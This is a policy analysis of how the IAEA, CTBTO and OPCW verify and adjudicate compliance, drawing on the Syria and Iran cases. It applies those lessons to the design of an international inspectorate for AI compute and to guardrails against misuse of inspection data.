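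The group would need a sponsor. The American-Chinese talks on AI could provide a mandate, as could the framework that Guterres wants within a year. The United States could still take part despite Trump's opposition to international regulation, because the group would have no regulatory power. It could also start without every major power. The Soviet Union was absent from the first session of the Group of Scientific Experts, which 16 countries attended in August 1976, but it joined within a year.

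## Who judges compliance, and what body could do so for AI

Experts can design and test sensors without accusing anyone, but once an agreement is in force, somebody has to decide whether an unexplained power reading or a missing rack of chips is a violation, and somebody has to respond. The IAEA, the CTBTO and the OPCW each divide these two tasks differently. Syria's chemical weapons have put the OPCW's arrangement under severe strain, and Iran's uranium has done the same to the IAEA's.

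### From an anomaly to a response

At the IAEA, judging compliance begins with the staff, or secretariat. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how they compare three kinds of information about each state: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other evidence such as news and tips from other governments. Software gathers published material twice a day and ranks each item by likely relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. The staff draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

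If the streams disagree and the state can't explain why, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. It can demand a remedy and report the state to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, the Board can make such a report if the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, even without proof of diversion. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance or suspend a member's privileges, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

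The CTBTO leaves findings about compliance to its member states. If the test-ban treaty enters into force, an on-site inspection will need approval from at least 30 of the 51 states on the CTBTO's Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it.

The OPCW's staff have gained a larger role in judging compliance. Their Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in Syria in 2014, could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW named culprits until 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

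| | IAEA | CTBTO | OPCW in Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence | Staff | Sensor network and data centre | Staff and designated laboratories |
| Who makes the finding | Board of 35 states | Each state for itself | Staff name the culprit; member states judge compliance |
| Who responds | Security Council | States, separately or through the UN | Member states can suspend rights; Security Council can impose sanctions |
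| What can stop the process | A lost vote in the Board or a veto in the Council | Disagreement among states | A lost vote among members or a veto in the Council |

### Syria

The OPCW's new investigation team published its first report in April 2020. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

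The suspension came four years after the attacks and did Syria little harm. Wasil notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) that stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. The convention does not allow the OPCW to remove a member, although Wasil writes that it can. He also notes that the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and that no official OPCW investigation of Russia followed.

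The power to name a culprit still had some value. The Syrian government and Russia could no longer point to the lack of an official finding, and the evidence was still on file when Assad's government fell in 2024.

### Iran

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at several undeclared places. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work and withdrew its inspectors. This chronology comes from an IAEA report of November 2026, published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement ten weeks later. A second war began in February 2026.

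Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA normally aims to detect the loss of such material within a month. By mid-November 2026, it had been unable to check this stockpile for 17 months.

In June 2026 the Board demanded information about the stockpile and access for inspectors, according to Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives these figures, though it dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026 instead of June 2025.

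Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American draft on the panel of experts that monitors UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members had voted for it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The General Assembly, which cannot overturn a veto, discussed it on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). On 27 October the Security Council met to discuss the referral. Russia and China objected but lost by 11 to 2 in a procedural vote, where the veto doesn't apply, according to Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026).

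On 13 November the IAEA reported that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to Iran's other facilities. It therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), though it did not claim that Iran had done so. The agency is also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected. Iran disclosed the plant shortly before the 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

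Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the military strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". That could excuse a delay in inspections, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding an updated list of material, which requires no visit. Such a list could, however, help an attacker choose targets. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, which draws on Iranian media, reports that the three countries told the Board in November that verification could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances that they would not recur. The United States backed the referral after bombing the sites it wanted inspectors to see, which made the procedure easier to criticize as partisan.

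The same procedure had worked much better twenty years earlier. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt some nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions, with Russia and China in favour. Wasil credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA had the same powers to refer a state in 2026, but Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, no longer supported punishing Iran.

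The 2015 deal shows that an automatic rule can get around a veto but can't make governments carry out the result. If a participant reported a serious breach, the UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China dispute that it was legal. As a result, the committee that oversees the sanctions has no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

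### The argument for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's Sam Altman and several scholars have pointed to the IAEA as a model for AI. Their case depends on four premises:

1. The risk from advanced AI is shared, so states have a common interest in limiting it.
2. Inspectors can monitor the thing that the agreement controls.
3. States will give inspectors the access they need.
4. Findings will have consequences.

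Governments at the first AI safety summit, in 2023, accepted part of the first premise by recognising the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". But Wasil points out that the atomic bombings had made the nuclear danger obvious before states founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will cause comparable harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a related objection by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They believe the major powers do not yet have a similar understanding of what would make AI stable.

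MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that governments don't all have to fear the same thing to support a halt, because it would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states. This makes a broad coalition easier to imagine. But two rivals that agree a race is dangerous can still each prefer winning it to halting.

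One objection to the second premise is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Inspectors can test for sarin, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present, and capability tests can't yet rule out danger. An agreement can avoid much of this problem by limiting the amount of computing instead. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

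This reply works for large training runs but will weaken with time. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the draft's upper limit, would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that in about a week at 40% utilisation. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

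The third premise is weaker than the comparison suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open some civilian sites to inspection. An AI agreement would have to open the most advanced facilities in the United States and China. The INF Treaty is a closer precedent because its resident inspections applied equally to Washington and Moscow.

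An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A limit on AI training could look just as unfair to China if it froze an American lead. American critics could make the opposite complaint, since MIRI openly accepts in its draft that the United States would give up its lead.

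The four-institutions paper proposes access to chips as the reward for accepting inspection. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules. This could attract most states, but it gives little leverage over the United States, whose companies design the chips, or over China, which is building its own.

Syria and Iran are evidence against the fourth premise. Iran's case in 2006 shows that findings can have consequences when the great powers agree, but the most important suspects in an AI agreement would be two permanent members of the Security Council, each able to veto sanctions against itself.

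If one side cheats on an agreement between rivals, the other can also respond by no longer complying, which requires no council vote. This threat deters cheating only if the other side would learn of a violation early enough to catch up, and carrying it out would restart the race. Wasil expects compliance to rise and fall with politics in any case, but he thinks an agreement would still be worth having if it gave researchers some decades to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

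There is therefore a much stronger case for copying the IAEA's staff than for copying its Board and its link to the Security Council. A trained international staff could collect evidence that third countries trusted, and a common set of facts would help even if the United States and China each judged compliance for themselves. The IAEA's procedure for responding to violations would be useful mainly against smaller states.

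### Rival designs

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation instead of giving the IAEA extra work. It would involve industry as the OPCW does and rely on continuous monitoring as the CTBTO does. Its network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteered. Unusual computing activity would trigger inspections without anyone having to make an accusation, but whoever set the trigger would largely decide who gets inspected. The Iranian snapback suggests that a host determined to keep inspectors out could dispute whether the trigger was valid.

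The four-institutions paper prefers to build slowly from rules that already exist. National regulators would first require risk assessments before large training runs, better security, and reports on how data centres use their chips. Internationally, the path has five steps:

1. Government institutes test frontier models.
2. They develop their international network.
3. AI summits agree on common safeguards.
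4. An international agency starts to monitor compliance.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Each step gives governments experience before they attempt a more intrusive one. But the September 2024 paper assumes that the United States will keep extending its own regulation. Trump revoked the main American executive order on AI in January 2025, and the companies' 2026 accord is voluntary. The path also offers little protection if dangerous systems arrive before the fifth step, and by the paper's own estimate, its institutions will take years or decades to build.

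MIRI's draft proposes an Executive Council, initially made up of the two leading powers, the United States and China. The Council would set policy, approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of a technical body. Its decisions would require consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Because these rules would let each country block inspections of its own sites, the draft also supports separate American and Chinese verification, so neither would have to rely on the joint body. The draft treats unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Its response to violations starts with diplomacy and sanctions, but it leaves room for states to disrupt a project by other means.

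Two rivals could also do without a joint body and rely on national technical means, such as their own satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their first missile treaties. The two governments discussed their suspicions in a private commission. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Satellites could detect the radar because it was too big to hide, but they cannot show what a cluster of chips is computing.

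In their treaty database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten promises not to interfere with national monitoring and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They suggest that an AI treaty with many members should include similar protections. States with good intelligence could then check the inspectorate's work, but most members could not.

Some scholars reject the nuclear comparison. Hatz lists their objections: AI is useful across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the risk, and the technology changes quickly. She replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, because it supplies concepts, draws attention to past failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Her reply is a good reason to study nuclear history,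 but not to copy a nuclear institution.

Krawec avoids the dispute about institutions by examining 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time. She thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of AI news, research and chip shipments without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting is somewhat harder because it depends on companies' goodwill. A full inventory of a data centre's hardware would need a central body that could compel companies to submit it. Part of the work could therefore begin before governments agree on an institution's design.

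### Where the designs part

The table shows what each design would mean in practice.

| Design | Members | Who controls the sensors | Who could obstruct a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inspectorate with automatic triggers | Many states | The inspectorate, beside national means | States that dispute the trigger or refuse entry |
| Gradual path | Countries with testing institutes first | Companies and national regulators, later an agency | National governments |
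| US-Chinese coalition | Two at first, then as many as possible | A joint technical body and each leading power | The United States or China, within the joint body |
| National means only | Two rivals | Each side controls its own | Nobody, but there is no common finding |

People disagree about membership partly because they disagree about which danger is most pressing. If the main danger is a race between the United States and China, an agreement between those two would address most of it, and a hundred other members would slow it down. If the main danger is that more countries acquire the technology, the two leaders need other countries to join. They would then have to offer those countries something in return, since Hatz notes that a club of advanced states risks deepening global inequality. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

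Whether countries believe a monitoring finding depends partly on who controls the sensors. China would worry about an American sensor in a Chinese data centre, and the United States would not trust a Chinese one. Joint equipment that sends the same signed readings to both sides would reduce these problems. It would also let each side reach its own conclusion, as the CTBTO's members do, without a vote that the other could block.

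Speed matters most in responding to an alarm. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a useful procedure would have to finish within four weeks. For example, the operator could have one day to explain the alarm, the verifier three days to re-run part of the job, inspectors a week to visit, and a panel another week to make a finding, or 18 days in total. The suspected chips would have to stop during that time. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for 18 days would cost about $8.6 million. The parties would need a fund to compensate operators for false alarms, or companies would resist every stoppage.

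Iran also shows the value of a rule for cases where nobody can establish what happened. Under an AI agreement, a long gap in the monitoring of a large cluster should count as a breach even if no one can prove that a forbidden training run took place. This rule would need exceptions for accidents and armed attacks, with a deadline for restoring the sensors.

### Guardrails against misuse

Verification gives inspectors detailed knowledge of other people's computers, and sometimes of the people who use them. The best-known abuse of inspectors' access happened in Iraq. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspectors' cover and equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The inspectors' commission, UNSCOM, never returned to Iraq. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

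An inspectorate for AI should do the same, and its rules should forbid states from using inspection data for trade policy, commercial advantage or military targeting. Such a ban would be hard to enforce once a government had the data, so a stronger protection is for the inspectorate to collect less. Sensors could keep detailed readings in sealed storage on site and send out only the result of an agreed check. Inspectors would open the storage after an alarm, with the host present and a record kept of who saw what. The people who maintain the sensors should not also decide whether a party has complied.

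A complete register of data centres is also a list of military targets, which is a particular concern after the attacks on Iran. Hatz describes a strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues that would keep every state's AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack, to deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. A state that took this threat seriously would have a reason to hide its clusters from inspectors. The parties could promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan have such an agreement for their nuclear facilities and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises.

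Governments could also turn the monitoring on their own citizens. MIRI's draft would centralise AI chips, monitor training runs and track researchers, and MIRI acknowledges in the accompanying text that these measures could help an authoritarian government. It argues that the present course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because others would see a certain loss of privacy for an uncertain benefit.

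The draft suggests multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, which the parties would have to turn into specific rules. For instance, the rules could require a national agency to get a court's permission before reading a researcher's messages, and could let researchers appeal to a body outside their own government if officials used the agreement to silence them. The inspectorate could also publish how many people it had interviewed and how often it had opened sealed data.

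The most intrusive powers could also expire after a few years unless the parties renewed them, which would force governments to show that the powers were still necessary. But an expiry date can itself cause a crisis. The three European governments started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, partly because the right to do so was due to lapse that October. Renewal dates for different powers should therefore fall in different years, so that a single dispute could not end all the monitoring at once.
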